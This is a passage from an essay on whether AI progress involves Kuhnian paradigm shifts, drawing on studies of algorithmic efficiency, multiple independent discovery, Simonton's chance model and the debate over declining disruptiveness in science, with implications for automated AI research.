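In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn separated two meanings of "paradigm". The first, a disciplinary matrix, is everything that members of a scientific community share. Dallas Baptist University's *Overview & Questions on Thomas Kuhn's 1969 Postscript* describes it as the elements a person needs for professional inclusion, including shared beliefs and "symbolic generalizations", which are laws or definitions that scientists can write as formulas. The second, an exemplar, is a model solution that forms one part of the matrix. Kindi's encyclopedia entry *Paradigm* also treats these model achievements as one of the word's two major senses. In mechanics, F = ma is a symbolic generalization,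 and the textbook solution for a swinging pendulum is an exemplar.

A field can therefore get a new exemplar while most of its disciplinary matrix stays in place. Kuhn counted quite small changes as revolutions. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he says that X-rays overturned a paradigm for physicists who worked with cathode rays, while astronomers could accept them as simply an addition to knowledge. The book's postscript allows for a revolution in a community of fewer than 25 people.

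Much of the disagreement about AI comes from differences in how large a change people have in mind when they say "paradigm shift". Wolf counts new laboratory tools as paradigm shifts, Scott Alexander counts the transformer, and Sutton means search and learning, which are more general than any architecture. A prediction that automated researchers will produce "a new paradigm" means little until the forecaster specifies which kind.

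### Tests for a shift

Kuhn gave no checklist, but his account suggests five tests:

- New model solutions: researchers learn the field from different solved problems. Franklin's analysis of the Leyden jar, an early device for storing electric charge, did this for the study of electricity.
- New standards for a good result: many physicists of the seventeenth century rejected innate attraction as an explanation, but by the middle of the eighteenth nearly all of them accepted gravity as exactly that.
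- Old skills devalued: Kuhn compared changing a paradigm to retooling a factory, an expense that makes sense only when the old tools no longer do the job.
- Old questions dropped: chemists before Lavoisier were expected to explain why metals are so alike. For much of the nineteenth century, nobody held it against a chemical theory that it could not explain such qualities.
- Terms that change meaning: Newtonian mass is conserved, while Einstein's can turn into energy.

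AI researchers more often use two other tests. One is a jump in performance, and the other is a change in which resource they can scale up to keep improving results.

Kuhn did not define a paradigm shift by a jump in performance or an increase in scale. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's when he published it. Clairaut greatly improved the predicted motion of the Moon's perigee without changing Newton's law. Physicists can build a much bigger particle accelerator to study the theory they already have. Measuring a jump in performance also requires an agreed standard, and a revolution may change that standard.

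The seven tests give different results for five episodes in the history of AI. The comparison includes AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 with an error rate of about 15 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent for the best rival. It also includes GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and o1, a 2024 model that was OpenAI's first trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning.

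| Test | Symbolic AI to learning | Deep learning after 2012 | Transformer (2017) | Large-scale pretraining | Reinforcement learning on reasoning (2024–2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model solutions | Yes: statistical speech recognition | Yes: AlexNet | Yes: a translation model | Yes: GPT-3 | Yes: o1 |
| New standards | Yes: accuracy on unseen examples | Little: same image tests | No: same translation scores | Yes: many tasks without separate training | Partly: accuracy for a given amount of thinking |
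| Old skills devalued | Yes: writing down experts' rules | Yes: designing image features | Some: designing recurrent networks | Yes: building a system for each task | Partly: writing solutions for models to copy |
| Old questions dropped | Yes: how to put common sense into logic | Some: which features to compute | Few | Some: how to parse a sentence as a first step | None clear yet |
| Terms change meaning | Yes: "knowledge" | Partly: "feature" | No | Partly: "learning" | Partly: "reasoning" |
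| Jump in performance | Gradual | Yes | Yes, and larger at larger scale | Gradual, with size | Yes, in mathematics and programming |
| Change in what can be scaled | Yes: data | Yes: network size | Yes: whole texts processed in parallel | Yes: unlabelled text | Yes: computation per answer |

The move from symbolic AI to learning has the best claim to be a revolution in Kuhn's sense. Researchers in symbolic AI tried to build intelligence out of explicit rules and logic. By around 1990, software companies were routinely producing simple expert systems, programs of rules taken from human specialists, which is a fair sign of normal science. "Knowledge" then meant statements a person had written down. For later researchers it could mean a pattern in millions of numerical weights that nobody can read, and the craft of interviewing specialists lost most of its value.

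Neural networks, the framework that eventually won, date from the 1940s and 1950s, before symbolic AI had its best years. The sociologists Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières describe the history of AI as a long contest between the two approaches, in which neural networks spent decades out of favour. Lakatos's picture of competing programmes fits this history better than Kuhn's single dominant paradigm. Popper had objected to Kuhn on similar grounds, arguing in the volume edited by Lakatos and Musgrave that at least three theories of matter had competed since antiquity.

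The transformer meets few of Kuhn's criteria for a paradigm shift. A machine translation researcher could adopt it in 2017 and keep using the same metrics on the same test sentences. Large-scale pretraining changed more. Researchers had built separate systems to translate, summarise and answer questions, but a single model could now attempt all three from written instructions. "Learning" came to include picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Vasant Dhar, who studies AI at New York University, draws similar boundaries. He uses Kuhn's framework to divide the history of AI into four paradigms (expert systems, machine learning, deep learning and general intelligence) and dates the last from large pretrained models.

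Reinforcement learning on reasoning is too recent to judge by the questions it has made researchers drop. It has revived an old question, because explicit step-by-step reasoning was a central concern of symbolic AI. Kuhn described such revivals. Quantum mechanics, for example, let chemists explain the colours of substances again after a century in which they had mostly stopped trying.

Kuhn also required the new paradigm to be incompatible with the old one. This condition is hard to apply to engineering because two network designs can both work, even in the same product, whereas two theories of gravity can contradict each other. The shift from symbolic AI meets the condition because it involved a disagreement about what intelligence requires. It is hard to identify a similar disagreement about the world behind the shift from recurrent networks to transformers.

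### How much a few changes contributed

The transformer matters far more when the test is performance. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They defined the gain from a change as f(C), where the old method needs an amount of computation C to reach a given performance and the new one needs C/f(C).

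They first trained small transformers and undid recent improvements one at a time. Most of these had saved less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so the tested changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. These changes included the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older network that reads a text one word at a time.

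Next they trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million weights. The error that better training could still remove fell as a power of the computation, and it fell faster for transformers. If it falls as C^(−α) for the LSTM and C^(−β) for the transformer, then

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − α/β),

which grows with C whenever β is larger than α. By their estimates the gain over the LSTM rises 63 per cent a year while computing budgets rise 4.1-fold, so it slightly more than doubles with every tenfold increase in computation. At the budgets of 2023, they extrapolate these gains:

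| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Other changes counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The transformer accounts for nearly three quarters of the measured progress, though it changed little by Kuhn's standards. This share is calculated on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The second change corrected a rule published in 2020 that allocated too much of any extra computation to larger models and too little to more data. The correction left existing systems in place and changed only how researchers sized the next ones.

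Gundlach and colleagues also found that the rate of progress depends on the baseline. One of their examples is the "mixture of experts" transformer, in which only part of the network processes each word. As budgets grow, the efficiency of these models rises by 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. The case that a revolution is under way would therefore look stronger with the LSTM as the baseline.

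The most troubling result for automated research is that a change of this kind may look modest in a small experiment. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at an easy error target and 29-fold at a harder one. Some methods might even do worse than the incumbent in small models and better in large ones. A workforce that tried thousands of ideas at one small size and kept the best would discard such methods. To find them, it would have to train each candidate at several sizes and compare the slopes of the scaling curves, which takes much more computation per idea.

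Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the study considerable weight but notes that it extrapolates from small experiments across five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues concede that better tuning might have improved the LSTM's slope, and they could only test changes made by 2023. Their total also falls short of the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5.

Better data may supply some of what is missing. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares two language models, Llama 2 from 2023 and Qwen3 from 2025. Qwen3's developers trained it on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics and code chosen to improve its benchmark scores, while Llama 2's training data was mostly ordinary web pages. Llama 2 can probably recall more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody considers that ability worth measuring. The example resembles a small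 Kuhn loss, since the newer model lost an ability that the field no longer valued.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the role of data directly by combining published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of text from the same years. They scored the resulting small models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, which already used a transformer, so these findings are consistent with the LSTM result. They suggest that model design has brought fairly small gains in efficiency since GPT-2, at least in small models.

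Patel and Han think work on models was valuable mainly because it removed failures that stop researchers from using more computation, such as training runs that become unstable as networks grow. They also cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could find many data improvements by training models on different data and comparing them. If so, extra puzzle-solving labour could speed up much of the kind of progress made since the transformer, without any new framework.

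### Whether the line can be drawn

AI forecasters have argued online about whether a "new paradigm" differs from an "incremental improvement". People who defend the distinction say that forecasts should not assume a single speed for all AI research. An automated engineer that writes and debugs code might make experiments five times faster while doing much less to speed up the search for ideas like those behind AlphaGo or the language model. Their opponents compare this dispute to the old debate about whether language models "truly understand". They ask whether newness is a matter of degree and how anyone could measure it. They also say that experts have repeatedly claimed language models would need a new paradigm to do some task, and that the models then did it within a year or two.

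That record is a good reason to distrust claims about what current methods can never do. It is weaker evidence that the distinction is meaningless, because an AI system could pass many tests that experts thought were beyond it without producing a new concept.

The two sides also read the history of the transformer differently. One compares it with the simplest neural networks and sees an obvious break, while the other sees a single step from the LSTM, made partly by assembling known parts. Researchers had introduced attention, the transformer's central mechanism, three years earlier for machine translation, and had developed several of its other components separately. Work published half a year after the transformer showed that LSTMs also improved along a smooth power law. AlphaGo, too, was partly an assembly of known parts. Earlier game programs had already used self-play, tree search and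 convolutional networks, and AlphaGo's developers found that the combination worked surprisingly well.

Some of the disagreement comes from conflating performance with design. Cars were not developed by breeding better horses, yet the cars of 1910 were only a little better than horses. A technology with a new design often starts out worse than the incumbent, as when early refrigerators sometimes contaminated the ice with ammonia. It improves while the incumbent is still better, then takes over when it is slightly ahead. The curve of the best available performance therefore stays smooth even though the design has changed completely. Smooth benchmark results are therefore poor evidence that no new framework is coming.

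Belief propagation, a method for working out probabilities by passing messages between connected variables, is harder to classify as either a paradigm shift or normal science. Judea Pearl proposed it in 1982 for reasoning under uncertainty. It needs so little computation that a person could do small examples by hand, so defenders of the distinction cite it as an idea that more computers and assistants would not have produced sooner. But Robert Gallager had published essentially the same method by 1962 for decoding messages sent over noisy channels, and a system that read every paper with Pearl's problem in mind might have found it. Still, Pearl wanted exact answers and kept to problems where the method gives them, while Gallager accepted approximate answers but did not see how widely his method applied. The largest advance came from combining their approaches, and whether to call that a new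 concept or a clever connection is mostly a choice of words.

Popper had made the general objection at the 1965 London conference where Masterman's essay originated. He said there must be many gradations between Kuhn's normal scientist and his extraordinary one, and gave the example of Ludwig Boltzmann, who largely followed Maxwell and started no major revolution but still fought the ruling fashion in physics. The episodes in AI support his view that newness comes in degrees, since each passes some tests and fails others. Citation-based measures such as the disruption index also give degrees rather than a yes or no.

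A difference of degree can still matter to a forecast. If the next advance resembles the transformer, which combined known parts and was judged by an existing measure of success, automated researchers can look for it by trial and error, provided they can test at several sizes. If it resembles the move away from symbolic AI, it may score poorly on the existing measure. A researcher in 1985 who scored programs by how clearly they could explain their conclusions would have marked down neural networks every time, and adding a thousand researchers who used the same score would not have changed the result.

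## Multiple independent discovery

Scientists and inventors often make the same discovery independently. Sociologists call such a discovery a multiple, and many of them think it shows that the discovery grew out of earlier work that all the discoverers shared. If so, the discovery did not depend on any one person, and a field with more researchers should reach it sooner.

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the American sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) compiled the best-known early list of multiples, with 148 cases. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, quotes two of their examples. Five men each had a claim to be the sole inventor of the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have been the first to run a railway on electricity. Ogburn and Thomas asked, wasn't the electric railway inevitable once railways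 and electric motors existed?

Robert Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, went further and argued that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples. He thought most look like the work of one person because publication stops others who were on the way to the same result. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives Merton's example of Henry Cavendish, who kept many of his discoveries to himself. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb found one of Cavendish's laws of electricity about twelve years after him, and Georg Ohm found another after about 46 years. Neither knew of Cavendish's work.

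Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, also argued that other people would eventually have made all of a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken many people to do so. Lord Kelvin, for example, learned that others had independently made at least 32 of his. This supports the hope that a large workforce can replace a rare talent. But Merton added that a discovery is inevitable only under conditions that nobody has properly identified. Historians know who solved a problem, but usually not how many others tried and failed, so they cannot say how many researchers a problem needs.

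The gap between two independent discoveries of the same thing gives a rough idea of how much time extra researchers could save. Suppose that once a discovery is ripe, researchers make it at random moments, on average λ times a year. The average wait for the first discovery is then 1/λ years, and so is the average wait between the first and the second. Kelly mentions three advances in nineteenth-century chemistry that different people made within about a month of each other. Taken at face value, a gap of a month suggests that the discovery had been ripe for only about a month, so a larger field could have made it a few weeks sooner at most. To save years, the extra researchers would also have had to speed up the preparatory work. The true gaps are probably longer on average, because historians are more likely to notice discoveries made close together.

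### Puzzle solutions and new frameworks

Most of the cases on these lists are puzzle solutions or inventions. Two of Kelly's three chemical examples, liquefying oxygen and extracting aluminium with an electric current, were goals chemists already had. The third, the discovery that a carbon atom's bonds point in fixed directions in space, comes closer to a new framework because chemists had to start treating their formulas as shapes. Nobody seems to have sorted a whole list this way.

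A multiple discovery can also contribute to a scientific revolution without being revolutionary itself. Carl Scheele and Joseph Priestley each isolated oxygen in the 1770s, and both explained it by the phlogiston theory. Lavoisier, who had heard about the gas from Priestley, made it the basis of a new chemistry that was mainly his own work.

Natural selection is the best example of two people independently reaching a new framework. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace had both collected plants and animals in the tropics, and both had read Lyell on slow geological change and Malthus on how populations outgrow their food supply. In 1838 Darwin worked out the theory that animals have more offspring than can survive, that those with useful variations survive more often, and that they pass the variations on. He wrote two accounts of it in the 1840s but published neither. Wallace had the same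 idea in 1858, during an expedition to what is now Indonesia, and posted an essay about it to Darwin. That July the Linnean Society of London heard papers by both men.

Wallace reached the idea independently, but twenty years after Darwin, so extra labour might have saved far more time than in the chemical examples. Patrick Matthew, a Scottish landowner, had published a version in 1831, in the appendix to a book about growing timber for ships, but hardly anyone noticed. The joint papers also made little impression, and the society's president remarked the following year that 1858 had brought no striking discoveries. The theory took hold only after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, with twenty years of evidence behind it.

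Merton thought repeated discovery helps because scientists overlook many ideas the first time. Machine learning researchers, for example, overlooked early observations of an effect called double descent. A larger number of naturalists would probably have found natural selection sooner and gathered the evidence faster, but they would still have needed years of fieldwork as well as books.

Energy conservation is a more doubtful case. In a 1959 essay, Kuhn examined twelve people who had grasped large parts of the theory between about 1830 and the mid-1850s. Four, including James Joule and Hermann von Helmholtz, stated a general law and applied it to measurements. Another four, including the French engineer Sadi Carnot, were convinced that heat and mechanical work convert into each other at a fixed rate. The rest, including Michael Faraday, believed that a single force lay behind heat, light,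 electricity and magnetism, and that nothing could create or destroy it.

Kuhn concluded that this "is not really the simultaneous discovery of energy conservation" (quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, 2014). He thought the twelve had found different pieces of the theory, which look alike only to someone who already knows how they fit together. He gave three main reasons why so many people came close at once. Physicists had recently found many ways of converting one kind of effect into another, such as batteries, which turn chemical reactions into electric currents. Engineers wanted to measure the work engines did. And several of the twelve had absorbed the ideas of German philosophers who looked for one principle behind all of nature. Extra puzzle-solving would have produced more of the first two, but it is hard to see how it would have produced the third.

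Historians thus have some freedom to decide afterwards which discoveries were the same. *Re-inventing Willis* uses a strict rule, counting a rediscovery only if someone reached the same result in the same way, and still finds that nearly everything it covers appeared at least twice. One example is the branching process, a mathematical model of how a family or population grows or dies out when each member has a random number of offspring. Irénée-Jules Bienaymé and Antoine Cournot discovered it in the 1840s, and others rediscovered it six more times over the next century. Mathematicians can state these results exactly, so it is easy to tell when two of them match, but two proposed frameworks seldom match so neatly.

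Backpropagation, which researchers use to train nearly all of today's neural networks, is a puzzle solution that later became part of a new framework. To improve a network, researchers need to know how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error. Testing the weights one at a time takes a million runs for a network with a million weights. Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to work backwards from the output, and finds the effects of all the weights with about as much computation as a few runs.

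Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson used a form of backpropagation around 1960 to plan flight paths. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish master's student, described the general procedure as a way to track rounding errors in computer programs. Paul Werbos developed it in his 1974 doctoral thesis and later applied it to neural networks, and David Parker and Yann LeCun each arrived at it in the 1980s. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986 by showing that networks trained this way could form useful internal representations of their data.

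Whether Kelley and Linnainmaa discovered the same thing as Rumelhart depends on whether the discovery was backpropagation itself or its use in learning machines, which neither of them was trying to build. The procedure needed no new framework, and more labour would probably have produced it earlier. But it could not change AI until researchers took neural networks seriously and had computers fast enough to train useful ones.

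### Simonton's chance model

Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist at the University of California, Davis, thinks that luck explains multiples better than ripeness does. Simonton, in *Abstracts 1-199*, summarises his 1979 analysis of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, which gave the most support to chance, followed by the intellectual climate of the time. In his model, many researchers each have a small, independent chance of making a given discovery. If on average μ of them would make it, the probability that exactly k do is

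P(k) = μᵏe^(−μ)/k!

This is the Poisson distribution, which people also use for the number of buses that reach a stop in an hour. *busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011) applies it to mathematics, treating each new proof of a theorem as an arrival. If the field has ten times as many researchers and each has the same chance as before, μ is ten times larger. For five values of μ, the model gives these probabilities:

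| μ | Nobody makes the discovery | One person does | More than one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 1% | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 36% | 19% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 99.95% |

At μ = 0.8, researchers miss 45 per cent of possible discoveries and make 19 per cent more than once. Simonton estimates that they miss over a third. Ten times the labour would raise μ to 8, and they would miss almost nothing. But an idea that starts at μ = 0.01 would still have only about a 10 per cent chance of being found. A thousand times the labour would raise its μ to 10 and make its discovery nearly certain, but an idea that starts at μ = 0.00001 would have only a 1 per cent chance. Most new frameworks probably start with a lower μ than ordinary puzzles because fewer people are looking for them, but nobody knows how much lower.

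It may seem odd that a list of multiples can reveal anything about discoveries that nobody made. In the Poisson distribution, the number of discoveries with three discoverers divided by the number with two is μ/3. In 1961 Merton reported 179 discoveries with two discoverers and 51 with three, which gives a μ of about 0.85. The model can then predict the rest of his list:

| Independent discoverers | Merton's cases | Poisson prediction |
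|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 179 |
| 3 | 51 | 51 |
| 4 | 17 | 11 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 0.3 |

The first two rows match because they were used to set μ. Discoveries with many discoverers are much more common than the model predicts, but still few in absolute terms. This helps explain how Simonton could report that the model predicted almost all the variation in such lists.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same excess in four collections, including Merton's 264 cases and 1,434 that Simonton had gathered over a decade. They conclude that multiples are not independent. That may be true, but the excess could also arise if μ differed greatly between discoveries. A few popular problems would then have many solvers and many neglected ones would have hardly any, even if every researcher worked independently. In that case, an average μ taken from a list of multiples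 is a poor guide to neglected ideas, which rarely get onto such a list. Simonton found a similar limit in 1986, when he simulated several chance processes. They all produced the same pattern of multiples but different numbers of discoveries that nobody made.

Li and colleagues also argue that breakthroughs are inevitable, which their data cannot show. They treat two highly cited papers as versions of one discovery if both displaced the same earlier paper, meaning that later researchers cited the new papers and stopped citing the old one. Their examples include two 1953 papers on the structure of DNA, one by James Watson and Francis Crick and the other by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling. But these were not independent, because Watson had seen an X-ray photograph that Gosling took in Franklin's laboratory. The data also contain only breakthroughs that somebody made, as the older lists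 do.

Their measure of displacement, the disruption index, can also hide multiples. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) explain why in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*. The index scores a paper from −1 to 1, and the score falls when later papers that cite it also cite its references. If two papers announce the same breakthrough and one cites the other, later authors usually cite both, and that one citation can move the citing paper's score from 1 to −1. Kim and colleagues built an alternative measure from the wider network of citations. The ten landmark papers on which the two measures disagreed most all belonged to simultaneous breakthroughs, although in some cases the same authors had published the breakthrough in two papers.

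### A thousand copies of one model

If automated researchers take over the work, the first assumption of Simonton's model to fail is that attempts are independent, because copies of one AI model share the blind spots that Jeannot warned about.

Suppose that only one AI model in twenty would ever take a certain idea seriously. A laboratory that runs copies of a single model then has at most a 5 per cent chance of finding it, whether it runs ten copies or a million. Ten models with unrelated blind spots would have up to a 40 per cent chance between them, and fifty would have up to 92 per cent. Real copies differ more than this example assumes, because their output is partly random and an operator can give each one different instructions and reading. But models from different companies learn from much the same text, so their blind spots are probably related.

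Merton thought that a second discovery also helps confirm the first, though he noted that people sometimes make the same error independently. Agreement between copies of one model confirms much less.

He also warned against planners who try to eliminate duplicated effort. Duplication may be wasteful on routine problems, which anyone who works on them seriously will solve. But funding only one team on a difficult and basic problem may lower the chance that anyone solves it. The operator of an automated workforce could easily make that mistake, since a central program can immediately detect that two agents are working on the same thing and stop one of them.

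### Lone discoveries and divided communities

Lists of multiple discoveries leave out discoveries made by only one person, so they show that multiple discovery happens but not how often. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure the rate across whole fields. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academic scientists, 63 per cent said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once. But only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened to their current project, and Clancy uses this figure to estimate a risk of about 2.5 per cent per project. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their models of proteins in a shared database before publication, 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. For American patents the figure is at most about 0.02 per cent.

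In Simonton's model, if 3 per cent of the discoveries people make were made more than once, μ would be about 0.06, and researchers would miss 94 per cent of comparable discoveries. This estimate is too pessimistic, because publication stops many others who would have made the same discovery. Clancy calculates instead that if the chance of someone else publishing an idea is 2 to 3 per cent a year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody will do so within twenty years.

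Independent discovery is more likely when researchers can see in advance that a discovery will matter. More teams work on proteins that look important, for example because humans have them or many papers already discuss them. The most popular group of proteins received almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical group. If the annual chance that someone else publishes an idea rises to 10 per cent, the chance that it goes unpublished for twenty years falls to 12 per cent. Clancy concludes that ideas whose importance only becomes clear later are the most likely to be lost if their discoverer gives up. Matthew's appendix on timber contained one such idea, and many new frameworks probably begin as ideas of this kind.

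Multiples can also serve as natural experiments. Michaël Bikard found 10,927 pairs of biomedical papers that later authors often cite together in the same bracket, a sign that both report the same discovery. Researchers can use such pairs to hold the discovery constant and study the effect of who made it or where. The structural biology database also shows the effect of coming second. Scientists who had finished their work before learning that someone had beaten them usually still published it, but received about 20 per cent fewer citations.

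Wars are a harsher test because they cut scientific communities off from each other. During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85 per cent. Paper titles suggest that the two sides' topics drew further apart each year until the war ended. If discoveries had been ready for whoever came next, the two sides should have kept finding much the same things.

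The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. In Moscow, Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold developed whole areas of mathematics that few Americans worked on. One problem had stumped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis for twenty years, and he had asked everyone in America who might have known the answer. When Soviet research became easier to reach around 1990, a Soviet colleague helped him with it.

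## New ideas as human research grew

Human research has already grown a great deal. In electrical and electronic engineering, for example, the number of papers published each year rose from about 10,000 to about 100,000. If more puzzle-solving brings new frameworks sooner, growth on this scale should have had some visible effect. Nobody keeps a reliable count of new frameworks, so researchers mostly study citations. They assume that when a new framework takes over, scientists cite its founding papers and stop citing the work it replaced.

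### Crowded fields

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014 in 241 subjects. It found that famous papers keep their position more easily in large fields. When electrical engineers published 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1 per cent received 8.6 per cent of citations and the least-cited half received 43.7 per cent. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1 per cent received 16.7 per cent and the bottom half just over 20 per cent.

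The list of leading papers also changes less in larger fields. Chu and Evans ranked each field's 50 most-cited papers and compared the order from one year to the next. The correlation, where 1 means no change in order, was 0.25 for a field with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000. In the largest fields, papers in the top 1 per cent received as many citations each year as the year before, on average, while those just below lost about 17 per cent a year.

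Chu and Evans suggest two causes. Readers who cannot keep up judge a new paper by its relation to papers they already know, so authors tie their work to famous papers and avoid ideas that are hard to place. New ideas also compete with one another, which Chu and Evans compare to grains falling on a pile of sand. If grains fall slowly, one can sometimes set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall quickly, many small avalanches interfere and none spreads far. In large fields, papers seldom became famous by gradually winning readers. Among papers from 1980 that eventually reached the top 0.1 per cent, the typical one took nine years in a small field and less than a year in a very large one.

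However, a field's most-cited papers could stay the same even if its paradigm changed. The same paper has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982. It describes a way to measure small amounts of protein, and biologists cite it because they use the method, which they could keep using through a paradigm shift. Chu and Evans say it would be hard to call the field stagnant. They also acknowledge that large fields tend to be older and may have settled on a canon for that reason. Field size still had an effect after they accounted for the passage of time, but they could not rule out other causes.

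### The disruption index

Li and colleagues' measure of displacement, the disruption index, also goes by the name CD index. To calculate it for a given paper, researchers look at later papers, usually from the next five years, and count

- F, those that cite the paper but none of its references,
- B, those that cite both the paper and at least one of its references,
- R, those that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

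The paper's score is

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R),

which runs from −1 to 1. Four invented papers, each with eight later papers citing it, show how it works:

| Paper | F | B | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most readers stop citing the older work | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Most readers cite the older work too | 2 | 6 | 2 | −0.4 |
| Same readers as the first, on a very popular topic | 6 | 2 | 192 | 0.02 |
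| No recorded references | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The third paper displaced older work among its readers as much as the first did, but its score is close to zero because so many other papers cite its references. The fourth automatically gets the highest possible score.

Chu and Evans found that disruptive papers make up a smaller share of larger fields. The last column multiplies their percentages by the number of papers:

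| Papers a year in the field | Share with a positive score | Share with a score in the top 5% of all papers | Number in that top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

Chu and Evans stress the falling share of highly disruptive papers, but the number of such papers matters more for how soon the next revolution comes. A hundredfold increase in papers came with about a sevenfold increase in highly disruptive ones, so extra work still produced more of them, but with steeply diminishing returns. However, a paper needed a score of only 0.0256 to count as highly disruptive, and the third invented paper would fall short simply because its topic is popular. The positive scores are better evidence of a decline, because R cannot change the sign of a score.

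The best-known study of the trend is Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*. They scored 45 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million American patents from 1976 to 2010, and found that average disruptiveness had fallen for both. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a literature survey that the same three researchers helped to write, reports that the study's measures based on wording supported this result, and that the number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same.

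A stable number of highly disruptive works fits Scott Alexander's expectation that a growing workforce roughly makes up for ideas getting harder to find. It also fits the explanation that scientists can absorb only so many new directions at a time, however many people propose them. A thousandfold jump in labour would produce a burst of new directions under the first explanation but very few under the second. The historical trend doesn't show which explanation is right, because the workforce grew gradually throughout.

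### Missing references

In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues argue that the decline comes from database errors. A bug in a plotting program left 972,161 papers with a score of exactly 1 off one of Park, Leahey and Funk's charts, although those papers were still in the main analysis. They made up about 4.3 per cent of the 22.5 million papers in the main database. In a similar database that Holst and colleagues could inspect more closely, 97 per cent of the papers with this score had no recorded references.

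A few per cent of papers can affect the average this much because nearly all other scores are close to zero. If the share of papers with no recorded references fell from 10 to 2 per cent, and the other papers still averaged zero, the overall average would drop from 0.10 to 0.02 without any change in the science.

When Holst and colleagues removed the papers and patents with a score of 1, the decline in the average score almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents. They also shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number each paper gave and received, and found nearly the same decline. Finally, they opened 100 of the papers recorded as having no references and found that 93 had some. They concluded that the average fell because record-keeping had improved.

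Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reply that their critics' database is worse than the one they used. They estimate that a fifth of the sample they could check was not research. The non-research items included editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and several books by Dr. Seuss. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had opened, 48 also appeared in the database used for the original study, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there. Park and colleagues add that some foundational papers cite nothing, so researchers should not exclude every paper without references.

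They also repeated the analysis using their critics' database, leaving out every paper with no references. The average paper's disruptiveness rank fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. On the same kind of scale, average team size rose by 28 points and the share of women by 13.6. In a separate analysis of the original data, they used their critics' statistical correction for missing references, and the average score still fell by 0.082, compared with a gap of about 0.091 between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize.

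Part of the disagreement may be about scale. Most scores lie close together, so a tiny change in score can move a paper past millions of others, and average ranks may fall a lot while average scores barely change. But the two groups also disagree about what the same statistical correction shows. Park and colleagues say that Holst and colleagues ignored a statistically significant decline in their own table, but with tens of millions of papers, even a very small decline will be statistically significant. Some decline in disruptiveness seems likely, since nearly 100 studies report one, but its size is much less certain than the first headlines suggested.

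The decline also does not necessarily mean that fewer discoveries are being made. In AFP (2023), Park says that people are not becoming less innovative as a species, and the historian Jérôme Lamy blames the pressure to publish, which leads academics to split their work into more papers. Splitting could lower the scores by itself because later authors tend to cite the related papers together, as they do with simultaneous breakthroughs, which also lowers the scores.

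Disruptiveness does not always decline as a field grows. Park and colleagues cite studies that found it rising in young or fast-changing fields, including AI. Few fields have grown faster than AI, so a field's maturity may matter more than its size.

### Smaller teams and AI tools

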